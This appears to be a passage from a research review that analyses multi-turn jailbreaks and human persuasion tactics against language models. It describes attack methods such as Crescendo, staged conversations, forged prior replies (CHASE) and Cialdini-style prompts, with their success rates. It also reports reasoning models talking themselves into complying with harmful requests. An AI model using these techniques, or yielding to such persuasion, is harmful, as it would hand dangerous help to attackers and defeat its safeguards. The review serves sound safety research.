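The match is less impressive than it looks, because nine is simply the value of k that fits, and anyone free to choose k can reproduce almost any increase. For example, single-turn attacks on the hardened circuit-breaker model succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, according to its developers. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo against that model with up to ten turns and ten retractions, or roughly twenty messages, and it succeeded in 54.2% of runs. With k = 20, the formula gives 1 − 0.962^20, or 53.9%. This agreement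 is a coincidence, because the 3.8% comes from different attacks with their own budgets.

### Are the attempts independent?

The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If instead 3% of requests always succeed and the other 97% never do, the success rate is 3% on the first try and still 3% after nine. Real requests fall between these two cases, and two studies reported enough data to check where. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

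| Attack and target | Measured by | One attempt (%) | Any of ten attempts (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | Russinovich and colleagues | 40.0 | 76.0 | 99.4 |
| Crescendo on GPT-4 | Russinovich and colleagues | 56.2 | 98.0 | over 99.9 |
| Human red teamers' conversations on GPT-4.1 mini | *MultiBreak* | 40.2 | 55.7 | 99.4 |
| RedQueen conversations on GPT-4.1 mini | *MultiBreak* | 6.2 | 21.8 | 47.3 |
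| CoSafe conversations on GPT-4.1 mini | *MultiBreak* | 1.9 | 4.4 | 17.5 |

PAIR is a single-turn method that keeps revising its message, while RedQueen and CoSafe are collections of prewritten conversations. The last three rows are the better test of retrying, because each attempt repeats the same messages without learning from earlier ones. The formula overestimates the effect of ten attempts every time, and by a factor of four for CoSafe, because some requests are much harder than others and repeating the hard ones achieves little.

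Retrying the same messages still raises RedQueen's success rate from 6.2% to 21.8%. That rise is smaller than Cisco's for GPT-5.4, but it is large enough that a comparison with unequal numbers of attempts cannot show that staging works.

Attempts can also depend on each other in the opposite direction, because an attacker who learns from refusals may do better on the fifth try than on the first. Success could then rise faster than the formula predicts. Within a conversation, a refusal that stays in the transcript may make the next refusal more likely, which would be a good reason for Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door jailbreak to delete refused messages. Because of these deletions, the final transcript can contain fewer turns than the number of messages the attacker sent.

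### The same last message, with and without the conversation

*Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) reports a cleaner test, which removes the extra chances. GPT-5 wrote 1,500 five-message conversations that start harmlessly and end in a harmful request. Seven models received each conversation in full and, separately, only its last message. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges 98% of the time.

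These are the results for the 1,000 conversations about illegal activities. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how often the last message, sent alone, would succeed at least once in five independent tries. Five tries use the same number of messages as one conversation.

| Model | Last message alone (%) | After four earlier turns (%) | Five independent tries alone, calculated (%) |
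|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | 46.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

For GPT-4o mini, an attacker would need about 58 independent tries of the last message to match what the five-message conversation achieved, so retrying is not a plausible explanation for the conversation's success. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that staging can work by itself.

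GPT-4o and GPT-5 also complied more often after the earlier turns, but an attacker might have done as well against them by sending the last message five times. The calculated figures of around 80% are surely too high, because real retries succeed much less often than the formula predicts. In one of *MultiBreak*'s tests, on a small DeepSeek model, the success rate rose from 29.3% with one attempt to 52.7% with five. If GPT-5 and GPT-4o responded to retries as that model did, five repeats would succeed more often than the staged conversation on GPT-5 and almost as often on GPT-4o.

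With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the earlier turns reduced the number of successes from 13 in 1,000 to 2. Retrying can't lower a success rate, so the conversation must have made the model more likely to refuse, unless the difference is chance. While designing the conversations, Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed that more frequent mentions of the sensitive subject led to more refusals.

In the 500 conversations about offensive content, the earlier turns raised GPT-4o mini's rate from 88.0% to 97.4% but lowered GPT-4o's from 73.8% to 66.0% and GPT-5 mini's from 78.8% to 68.2%. These models mostly complied with the last message even without the earlier turns, so persuasion could add little.

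All 1,000 conversations about illegal activities follow one script with the subject changed, and Kumarappan and Mujoo picked that script because it had worked well in earlier trials. A different script could reverse the ranking of the models. The last message also gives a made-up professional reason for asking, so even the single-message condition includes a persuasion tactic. The comparison isolates the effect of the four earlier turns, but it cannot show how much of that effect comes from contrast, continuation or dispersal.

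### Whole conversations in one message

If a staged attack needs separate turns, it should become less effective when someone puts the whole conversation into one message. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the AI security company AIM Intelligence, tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*. They used the 537 conversations in the MHJ dataset, which human red teamers had written. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), leaves out the model's replies and arranges the attacker's messages in one of three simple layouts.

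They report that the single messages outperform the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points, with success rates of 89.0% against 71.5% on GPT-4o. But the higher rate takes the best of three layouts, chosen separately for each conversation, while the lower rate comes from one replay of the original. The retry argument applies to this comparison too, except that here the single-turn side gets the extra tries.

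Individually, the single-message layouts did no better overall than the original conversations. Ha and colleagues tested three layouts on four models, and the single message had a higher success rate than the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and a lower one in the other six. The differences ranged from −7.8 to +14.3 points. On Llama 3 70B, all three layouts did worse than the conversations. The results were similar for a safety filter they tested, where only the best-of-three figure exceeded that of the original conversations.

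Under a stricter standard that counts only replies with the maximum harmfulness score, the conversations succeeded more often than the single messages in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the replayed conversations reached the maximum, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the single messages. This may be because a single reply to a whole list of requests covers each one more briefly.

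Although the results do not support the title's claim that one shot is enough, they show that an attack can keep much of its effectiveness without separate turns or the model's own replies. This counts against continuation as a general explanation. It counts less against staging, because the single message still contains the attacker's requests in their original order, from mild to harmful. One of the layouts also resembles computer code, which may have its own effect.

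The comparison also puts the conversations at somewhat of a disadvantage, since recordings cannot adapt to a new model's replies. Ha and colleagues also found tactics that seemed to depend on having multiple turns, such as telling the model to continue from its refusal, which makes little sense before the model has refused anything.

### Plans that ignore the replies

Unlike M2S, SEMA keeps the turns but removes the feedback. Its attacker, a language model, writes all its messages before sending the first. The program then sends them in order, whatever the target replies, and the judge scores only the last reply. The attacker therefore cannot reword a refused message or benefit from a lucky reply halfway through.

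An attacker evidently does not need feedback during a conversation to succeed in it. With one attempt per request, SEMA, which does not adapt to the target's replies, succeeded on 80.1% of the requests in the AdvBench benchmark, averaged over three target models. Crescendo, which does adapt, succeeded on 39.9%. Feng, Liu and colleagues wrote Crescendo's messages in conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and replayed them on the other two models, which put Crescendo at a disadvantage on those two. On GPT-4.1 mini itself, SEMA succeeded on 83.3% and Crescendo on 48.5%.

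It may need feedback beforehand, though. Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning in many trial conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, so in a sense the retries took place before the test. Training also used 80% of the AdvBench requests, so SEMA's 75.0% on a second benchmark, HarmBench, is a better guide to its performance on new requests.

In the most relevant experiment, Feng, Liu and colleagues trained attackers limited to one, three, five, seven or ten turns and compared how often each succeeded in a single attempt. Success peaked at seven turns and fell at ten, possibly because the small attacker model could not write a good ten-turn plan. All five attackers had the same kind of training, so this is good evidence that extra turns help even without extra attempts. However, the total length of the messages rose and fell with the success rate, so a single longer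 message might have worked just as well.

A single-turn attack with many attempts can succeed more often than a staged attack with one. On GPT-4.1 mini, the single-turn attack Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench requests with one attempt each and on 93.5% with up to fifty. SEMA, a staged attack, succeeded on 79.8% with one attempt and 96.8% with five. Attackers may not need staging if they can retry freely, but they have much more reason to use it if the company blocks them after a few refusals.

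Staging can also make an attack miss its goal, because the conversation can drift into something harmless. Feng, Liu and colleagues call this intent drift. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, an attack called ActorAttack avoided a refusal on 88.3% of the AdvBench requests, but a judge that read the content counted only 6.5% as successes. Sometimes a request that seems milder than the original really is, and the model is right to answer it.

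*MultiBreak* also reports a growing advantage for longer conversations, but its comparison has another problem besides the mismatched sources and selection described earlier. ADV-LLM, the program that wrote the single-turn versions, does poorly against some targets, which makes the multi-turn attack look stronger by comparison. In tests by Feng, Liu and colleagues, ADV-LLM succeeded on 63.7% of the AdvBench requests with Llama 3.1 8B but on only 6.7% with GPT-4.1 mini, and both models are among MultiBreak's targets.

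MultiBreak's most striking figure, an increase of up to 44.8 points with six turns, comes from the five categories of harm in which single-turn attacks were least successful. Categories chosen for their low scores will tend to score higher on any second measurement, because some of the low scores were due to chance. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that staging a conversation helps.

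### An experiment that would separate staging from retries

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) takes a step toward a fair comparison by giving single-turn and multi-turn attacks roughly the same number of messages to the target. Each multi-turn attack gets one attempt of at most five turns. PAIR, one of the single-turn attacks, can revise its message up to five times without the target seeing the earlier versions. But the attacks also differ in how they write their messages, so a gap in their results could still come from better writing.

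To isolate staging, an experimenter should use a single attacker with a fixed number of messages, say ten, and run it under three conditions:

- The attacker sends its strongest single message ten times, each time in a new conversation.
- The attacker sees every reply and can revise its message, but each message starts a new conversation, so the target never sees the earlier ones.
- The attacker sees every reply, and all ten messages belong to one conversation.

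The same judge should score all ten replies in each condition. If only retries matter, the three success rates will be about equal. If the attacker benefits from learning, the second condition will beat the first. The third condition must beat the second to show that the earlier turns themselves change what the target does.

The attacker has to write its messages for the condition being tested, because a message that refers to an earlier reply makes no sense in a new conversation. The experimenter should also repeat each condition many times per request and report the results for each request separately. An average success rate of 3% could mean that every request has a small chance of succeeding, or that a few always succeed and the rest always fail. Retrying a failed request would help the attacker only in the first case.

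If the third condition works best, two small changes would help explain why. Putting the finished conversation into one message would show whether the separate turns matter, and replacing the model's replies with neutral text would show how much continuation contributes.

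## Whether human persuasion tactics change what models do

An attacker has to decide what to say and in what order. Salespeople and fundraisers face the same decisions, and psychologists have studied their tactics for decades. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so tactics that work on people might also work on models.

### Cialdini's seven principles

The psychologist Robert Cialdini grouped common tactics under six principles in 1984 and later added a seventh, unity.

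| Principle | Idea | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts and officials | A patient changes diet because a doctor advises it |
| Commitment | People try to act consistently with what they have already said or done | Someone who signed a petition to save a park later helps to clean it |
| Liking | People cooperate more with those they like | A diner tips a friendly waiter more |
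| Reciprocity | People return favors | A shopper buys cheese after a free sample |
| Scarcity | People value what is limited or about to run out | A traveler books because only two rooms remain |
| Social proof | People copy others like themselves | A tourist picks the crowded restaurant |
| Unity | People favor members of their own group | A graduate hires someone from the same college |

Experiments with people support these persuasion principles, though the effects are not always large. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1966 study in which nurses more often followed improper medical orders when the caller claimed to be a physician.

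The foot-in-the-door tactic follows a small request with a larger one and relies on commitment. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, traces the human research on it to a 1966 paper by Freedman and Fraser. In the door-in-the-face tactic, the persuader makes a request large enough to be refused, then retreats to a smaller one. In the original field experiment on door-in-the-face, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request.

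Later meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, found much smaller average effects for door-in-the-face, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15 according to Jordan. If roughly half of people agree to a request, that means a difference of about 7 to 15 percentage points, less than half the gap in the first experiment. The effect can also reverse if the opening request is excessive or if a different person makes the second one. These figures do not apply to foot-in-the-door, but they show how much a famous experiment can exaggerate a tactic's usual effect.

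### How much the tactic matters among people

Even among people, a persuader's tactics may not predict the outcome well. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) analyzed 1,017 online conversations in which one paid participant tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. The other person donated in 53.6% of the conversations. Three language models labeled the persuaders' 10,600 messages with 41 strategies in 11 categories.

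The strategy categories barely helped predict who would donate. Petrova and colleagues found that they had a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, where 0 means the predictors do no better than the overall average and values near 1 mean nearly perfect predictions. Adding how positive and how interested the other person sounded raised the pseudo-R² to 0.082.

When the persuader tried to induce guilt, 32.7% of conversations ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the others. When the persuader used reciprocity, such as offering to match the donation, 72.2% ended in a donation, compared with 52.2% of those without it.

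However, persuaders may resort to guilt because they are already failing, or offer to match a donation because the other person already seems willing. Consistent with this, 45.9% of people donated when guilt first appeared early in the conversation, but only 15.6% did when it first appeared late. The average conversation also contained four or five strategies, so a record of which ones appeared could miss a strategy that works only at the right moment.

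The persuaders chose their tactics as they went, so we can't tell from these conversations whether a tactic caused a donation. To test that, researchers have to assign the tactics in an experiment, which is easy when the target is a language model.

### The July 2025 experiment

Meincke and colleagues, whose team was led from the Wharton School and included Cialdini, tested all seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesize lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic.

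They wrote a pair of prompts for each combination of principle and request. The treatment prompt used the principle, and the control prompt left it out or neutralized it but kept a similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for instance, the treatment cited a famous AI developer and the control cited someone with no knowledge of AI. They ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in total, and a language model judged whether each reply complied.

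Average compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the treatments. The results for each pair, in percent, were:

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, treatment | Drug, control | Drug, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 | 72.4 | 4.7 | 95.2 |
| Commitment | 18.8 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Liking | 28.3 | 49.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 | 22.5 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
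| Scarcity | 13.2 | 85.1 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Social proof | 90.4 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Unity | 2.1 | 46.5 | 29.6 | 54.2 |

Three of the seven principles involved more than one turn. In the commitment treatment, the model first granted a milder request of the same kind, while the control was the bare request. Reciprocity and scarcity used two turns in both treatment and control, and the researchers generated the first reply once and reused it. The other four principles used a single message.

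Commitment had the largest effect, but its treatment also differed most from its control. The commitment treatment is the only one in the study that tests the effect of an earlier exchange, and the study did not hold conversation length constant in that test.

When the researchers tested requests involving three more insults and two more drugs in another 70,000 conversations, the average rise was 28.4 points instead of 38.7. Commitment was still the most reliable principle, but the order of the other six varied.

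The prompts had much less effect on GPT-4o, a larger model. Out of 49 combinations of principle and request, there were 12 in which GPT-4o always complied without the principle and 10 in which it never complied with or without it. Meincke and colleagues excluded those 22 and reported that compliance rose from 23% to 33% in the remaining 27. Compliance did not rise in any of the excluded combinations, so the average rise across all 49 was at most about six percentage points.

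### The May 2026 experiment

The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on harder requests. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Every request asked for help synthesizing one of six regulated substances from different classes, including an opioid, a stimulant and a barbiturate.

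To choose the substances, the researchers ran a pilot test of every candidate on the US government's lists of controlled drugs and precursor chemicals, kept those that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, and drew one per class. This selection leaves room for a tactic to show an effect, but the results describe borderline requests. A tactic that works on those may do nothing for a request that a model always refuses.

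The researchers ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, or 126,000 conversations in total. A language model graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance. A partial reply named the chemicals but withheld key details such as quantities or temperatures. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the control rate as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that the published percentages include partial replies. Two people checked a sample of 70 conversations, and their grades correlated with the grading model's at about 0.73.

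Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. By principle, averaged over the three models and six substances, the results were:

| Principle | Control (%) | Treatment (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Commitment | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Unity | 23 | 45 | 22 |

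Commitment accounts for about a third of the total rise, and the other six principles average about 12 points each. In Meincke and colleagues' published examples, commitment is the only principle that uses an earlier turn, and only the treatment includes that turn. The study is therefore mostly evidence about single messages.

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Individual results can be far from the average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that the unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one steroid, although the average rise for unity was 22 percentage points.

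The same article says that a persuasive prompt "more than" doubled the odds of compliance, but the overall rates give an odds ratio of 1.93 (from 0.353/0.647 to 0.513/0.487). The 2025 averages give a ratio of about 5.2, and Jordan cites 1.46 for door-in-the-face in people. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the 2026 effect is much closer than the 2025 effect to the size of effects in people.

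### Why the later effects are smaller

The average rise fell from about 39 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026. Meincke and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the models. The 2025 model was smaller and did not reason before answering, while the newer ones sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning. One model's reasoning described a compliment as an attempt at flattery.

The reasoning explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. All three newer models had reasoning switched on, and they were not compared with the same models with it switched off. In the pilot, the 2025 prompts had a small effect on GPT-4o even though it does not reason before answering, which is evidence that reasoning is not the only cause.

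The researchers also say that the 2025 study included an easier request, the insult. Their 2025 results are evidence against this explanation, because the average rise was 39.3 points for the insult and 38.0 for the drug, lidocaine. Dropping the insult would have made almost no difference. Lidocaine may still be an easier request than the controlled substances used in 2026.

The researchers also had to make the tactics subtler because, Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan, newer models comply much less when they detect one. In the 2026 scarcity prompts, for example, the sign of time pressure was one detail in a longer technical message. A subtler cue might have a weaker effect even on an old model. But the old prompts might have had no effect on the new models, or lowered compliance, in which case the 16 points would understate how much resistance had increased.

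The choice of substances, the use of three grades instead of two, and the new control prompts could each have changed the result too. Separating these explanations would require running both sets of prompts on both generations of models, with the same requests and the same judge. Running the newer models with reasoning on and off would then show what reasoning contributes. Across the two studies, the effects were smaller in the newer models, but this is not enough to say how much safer those models are.

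### The forty tactics of 2024

Cialdini's list is short, and jailbreak researchers more often use a 2024 taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, which groups 40 tactics into 13 strategies. Zeng and colleagues used these tactics to rewrite harmful requests. Their success rates are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the names.

The taxonomy includes several of Cialdini's principles and many other tactics. *Guarding the Guardrails* sorts these tactics into larger groups, including appeals to logic and evidence, appeals to emotion, and threats. Some tactics are honest, such as giving a sound argument, while others consist of lying. Misrepresentation, for example, means pretending to be someone else or making false claims about the situation.

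*IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested open models with persuasive requests in English and several Indian languages. Endorsement by an authority, misrepresentation and logical appeal worked much better than appeals to confirmation bias, which affirm what the listener already believes. Attacks succeeded more often in English and Hindi, where the models were more fluent. Low success rates in some other languages often reflected the models' poor command of the language, so they should not count as evidence of better safety training.

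Studies that use the same name for a tactic may not have tested the same thing. Petrova and colleagues started with 45 candidate strategies and merged several that were hard to tell apart. Even with 41 strategies, their three language models all chose the same label for only 34.1% of the messages. If one study finds that emotional appeals work and another finds that they don't, the studies may have defined "emotional" differently.

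In people, the door-in-the-face technique depends on the person first refusing a larger request. Jordan points out that Zeng and colleagues wrote it as a single message, so the model never refused one. The version they labeled door-in-the-face ranked near the bottom of the 40 tactics, but that is little evidence of how well the real two-step version works.

Rewriting a request can also change what it asks for. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material and, without adding persuasion, rewrote each to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then always complied with 263 of them. A persuasive rewrite that also shifts the request toward explanation will therefore look successful unless the judge compares the reply with the original goal.

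The way a study counts successes can also favor a long list of tactics. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* counts a harmful request as a success if any of its persuasive versions works. Extra attempts can raise this total even without varied tactics, so it cannot show that variety helped.

Most of this work also treats a tactic as part of a single message. Feng and colleagues criticize fixed templates by drawing on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer research about how people recognize persuasion attempts and then reinterpret the message. A template cannot adapt when that happens. Newer models reportedly resist obvious tactics, which suggests that recognition could matter for models too, but the Wharton experiments did not let an attacker change tactics after being recognized.

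### When the model supplies the justification

An attacker can have the target model write the arguments for complying. According to the psychologist Anthony Greenwald's cognitive response theory, people are persuaded largely by the thoughts they have in response to a message, and less by the message itself. *Self-Persuasion* applies this idea to language models with a program, Persu-Agent, that leads the target model to write reasons why answering the request would be acceptable.

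The reported average success rate is 84%, compared with at most 73% for earlier methods. The 11-point advantage is hard to interpret without knowing whether every method had the same query budget and judge.

Models can also produce such justifications without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied reasoning models after further training on harmless reasoning tasks. Before answering a harmful request, the models sometimes wrote that the user probably wanted to understand the subject and did not intend to use the answer. After writing justifications of any type, the models were more compliant and their measured perception of harm was lower.

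This fits the idea that a model's own reasons affect what it does next, though a model that was already likely to comply might also write a justification before complying. It is also unclear whether self-persuasion depends on the model having written the reasons itself. In the Microsoft study of Crescendo, models generally still complied when the researchers moved the model's replies into a user's message. If the same is true of justifications, Persu-Agent works because it gets relevant text into the transcript, and the theory about people's own thoughts adds little to the explanation. A direct test would compare how often a model complies when the same justification appears as its own reply and when it appears in the user's message.

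### From a wording to a principle

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning they behave in some ways as if they were human. They suggest that human text contains many examples in which a credential, a favor or a compliment comes before agreement, and that models learn this pattern. Training on human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative replies. The researchers say they don't know whether this is the cause, and their experiments did not vary the models' training.

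The experiments do establish that particular wordings raised compliance. To conclude that the principle behind a wording works, one also has to assume two things:

1. The treatment and the control differ only in the principle.
2. Other wordings of the same principle would have a similar effect.

The 2025 control prompts are a reason to doubt the first assumption. All seven asked the same question about the drug, and none was meant to persuade, but compliance ranged from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% for the liking control, which praised humans in general and asked for a favor. That 99-point difference is as large as the effect of the strongest treatment.

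Both versions of the scarcity prompt began with an exchange in which the model agreed to help with an unspecified task, so even the control contained something close to another principle, commitment. The drug request succeeded 47.9% of the time with this opening and no time pressure. The insult request succeeded slightly less often with this opening than it did as a bare request.

The size of an effect also depends on the control. Unity raised compliance with the insult request by 44 points, from 2.1% to 46.5%. But the bare request succeeded 18.8% of the time, and compared with that, the rise was about 28 points. For reciprocity, using the bare request as the control reduces the rise from 10 points to about 4.

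As for the second assumption, repeating a prompt a thousand times measures its success rate very precisely, but doesn't show how well other prompts would work. The 2025 study used only one pair of prompts per request for each principle. Its margins of error account for randomness in the model's replies but not for variation between wordings, which could be much larger. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge part of this, warning that small changes in wording might alter the effects and that nobody should use their results to rank the principles.

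The wording can also change what the model can infer about the request. In the 2026 unity example, the treatment changes the person asking from a stranger to a family member. The rise in compliance could come from a learned preference for one's own group, which is the unity principle's explanation, or from a stranger who asks about a controlled drug being more suspicious than a relative who does. Comparing a relative with a long-standing colleague from another group would help distinguish these explanations.

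Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan in an interview that models are more likely to comply with a request if a survey of people supposedly favors it, while a survey of AI systems has no effect. Social proof works on humans through the behavior of people like them, and the equivalent for a language model would presumably be other language models. However, the 2025 prompts cited other models, and compliance with the drug request rose from 1.0% to 17.5%. Either the newer models respond differently or the wording of the prompts mattered more than the principle of social proof.

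Jordan's experiment is a useful check on commitment because the final request is identically worded in every condition. It tested nine models, including the three from the 2026 Wharton study, on 60 requests for a negative opinion about real institutions. In one condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution. Compliance fell on all nine models, including from 29.8% to 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. It should have risen if any earlier cooperation made a model more willing.

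The two results do not contradict each other, since the subject matter differs, but they suggest that compliance rose in the Wharton study for some reason other than commitment in the human sense. In the Wharton prompts, the earlier reply was the same kind of answer the attacker wanted, and the model may simply have continued the pattern. Jordan's factual question did not create such a pattern.

Jordan also tested door-in-the-face on the same models, with a real refusal of the larger first request. It made no clear difference on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and it lowered compliance by 16 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Some other models responded in the opposite way. The technique has decades of support in people, but it failed on all three models that had responded to each of Cialdini's principles. This is hard to reconcile with a general human-like susceptibility to persuasion.

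The best evidence for the principles is that all seven raised compliance in the 2026 results. If each were as likely to lower compliance as to raise it, this would happen by chance only one time in 128. That calculation holds only if the principles are independent and the prompts are a fair sample of possible wordings. The sample was not fair, because the researchers had already adjusted their prompts to get around the models' resistance. Their description of the 2025 results as an "existence proof" is more accurate than the claim that models respond to persuasion the way people do.

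This distinction matters to developers, though not to attackers, who need only one wording that works. Training a model to resist one appeal to authority will protect it against others only if they work for the same reason.

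## Trust, commitment and memory in people and in models

A small first request or a friendly remark makes people easier to persuade because, for example, they want to be consistent or they like the speaker. A model may have a working equivalent of these motives, or the words may make a certain reply more probable without one.

### Four human traits and their nearest equivalents

| Trait | In a person | A tactic that relies on it | What could play a similar part in a model |
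|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | An expectation, based on experience, that someone is honest and means well | Building rapport before asking | Text that makes an honest, well-meaning user seem likely |
| Commitment | A wish to act in line with earlier words and deeds | Foot-in-the-door | Earlier replies in the transcript, which make similar replies more probable |
| Memory | A record of past dealings that other people cannot edit | Reminding someone of an old promise | The transcript, and any notes that the software carries into later chats |
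| Fatigue | Growing difficulty in keeping up an effort, such as refusing | Asking again and again | A long transcript, in which early instructions may count for less |

Trust between people usually rests on things that are hard to fake quickly, such as years of kept promises. A bank clerk who doubts a caller can hang up and call back on a known number. A model in a plain chat has only the user's words, so an attacker can write everything its "trust" depends on in a few paragraphs.

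People remember making a commitment, so it affects them even when nobody mentions it. A model's earlier agreement affects its later replies only while that agreement is in the transcript.

Fatigue has the weakest equivalent in models. A model goes through the same kind of computation for its fortieth refusal as for its first, and its weights don't wear out, but the text it processes gets longer. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and others in which models playing a character set by the system prompt kept to it less well within a few turns. Li and others attribute this to "attention decay", meaning that the model gives less weight to the system prompt as it computes each new word fragment. An attacker who drags out a conversation might benefit from this, but the effect is more like a person losing track of their instructions than giving in from exhaustion.

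### An argument that the tactics should fail

Someone who takes these differences seriously could argue as follows:

1. Each tactic works through a human trait, such as a wish for consistency.
2. Language models lack that trait.
3. A tactic does nothing without the trait it works through.
4. Persuasion tactics should therefore fail on language models.

The conclusion is false if it means that persuasive wording has no effect, because the Wharton prompts raised average compliance for all seven of Cialdini's principles. A defender of the argument could answer that the prompts worked for unrelated reasons, such as making the request look more legitimate. The prompts would still be a problem for developers, but the explanation would matter to anyone who hopes to use psychology to predict which wording will work next.

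Meincke and colleagues accept that models lack subjective experience, but argue that persuasion tactics can work without it. On their "parahuman" account, models reproduce behavior learned from human text without having the motives behind it. In 2025 they suggested that some aspects of human social cognition might emerge from statistical learning alone, without consciousness or a biological brain. In 2026 they called the weakness "sociological, not technical" and a general property of today's models, because it appeared in models from three companies.

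Those three companies probably train on much of the same public text, so their models are not three independent tests, although the parahuman account does attribute the susceptibility to shared text. Persuasion still worked on models that reason before they answer, and Meincke and colleagues infer from this that the susceptibility lies beneath explicit reasoning. Their result does not show this, because a model could equally have been persuaded while reasoning. To locate the effect, researchers would have to closely read the reasoning that came before compliant replies.

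Models' internal representations provide better support for the idea that chatbots inherit human behavior. Lu and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, recorded these representations in three open models while the models played 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and while they answered in their usual role. The researchers subtracted the average representation for the other characters from the average for the usual role, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis measures how close the model is to its usual role.

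Lu and colleagues then took two models that had not had chat training and pushed their representations toward the Assistant end. When the models completed sentences about themselves, they more often described supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants. The researchers conclude that the chatbot persona draws mainly on helpful human characters that the model already knew from its training text. A persona built from such characters may well react to friends and experts as those characters do. The study did not test persuasion, so this is plausible but unproven.

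### What human-like responses would predict

Any language model's reply depends on the text before it, which can be called plain conditioning. The parahuman account makes the narrower claim that earlier text changes the reply in the way it would change a person's. An effect of earlier text is therefore not evidence for the parahuman account, which has to be tested on predictions that plain conditioning doesn't make.

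Small favors can help test whether models tend toward consistency as people do or only continue patterns. A person who has signed a petition for a park may later help clean it out of a wish to be consistent, although the two acts have little in common. If models have a similar tendency, a harmless favor should make them more willing to grant a different kind of request. If they only continue patterns, the favor should help the attacker only when it resembles the request that follows. Jordan found that a harmless factual question lowered compliance on all nine models. This supports the second explanation, since a neutral reply may have set a pattern of neutral replies. The finding is the most direct challenge to the parahuman account so far, although it comes from requests for opinions rather than dangerous information.

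People also copy other people more readily than they copy machines. Meincke and Shapiro claim that surveys of people sway models while surveys of AI systems do not. This difference would fit a model that has learned human habits, and plain conditioning gives no reason to expect it. But they gave no figures, and their own 2025 prompts are evidence against the claim.

A person who notices flattery may become less cooperative than if nobody had flattered them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models do the same and "rebel" when they detect a tactic. Safety training could also cause this, if developers have trained their models to refuse manipulative requests. Testing harmless requests would distinguish the two explanations. A model that has learned human resentment should also become less helpful when someone uses obvious flattery to ask it to proofread an essay, whereas a model trained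 to refuse manipulative requests for harmful material should proofread it as usual.

Finally, a promise binds the person who made it. If someone else made the promise in their name, they can disown it.

### An agreement the model never gave

If an attacker forges a neighbor's signature on a petition and then asks the neighbor to help with the campaign, the neighbor won't remember signing the petition and will have no reason to feel committed. A model has no memory of the conversation apart from the transcript, and an attacker who controls the transcript can write the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages.

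If a forged agreement works as well as a real one, the effect does not depend on the model having actually agreed. The model may treat the forged reply as its own and act consistently with it, as a person with amnesia might honor a promise after seeing a convincing record of it. Alternatively, the words may have the same effect regardless of who wrote them.

*CHASE* (Hao, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests forged agreement on a large scale. The method first jailbreaks Qwen1.5-72B, an older model that gives in easily, using short scripted conversations that disguise a harmful request and approach it gradually. Each request has six versions of the script. GPT-4 picks out the conversations that contain harmful answers, and a program inserts one into the target's transcript as though the target had written the replies. The program then adds a fixed closing message that asks for more detail without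 naming the request and tells the model not to refuse. If the target still refuses, the program tries the next conversation.

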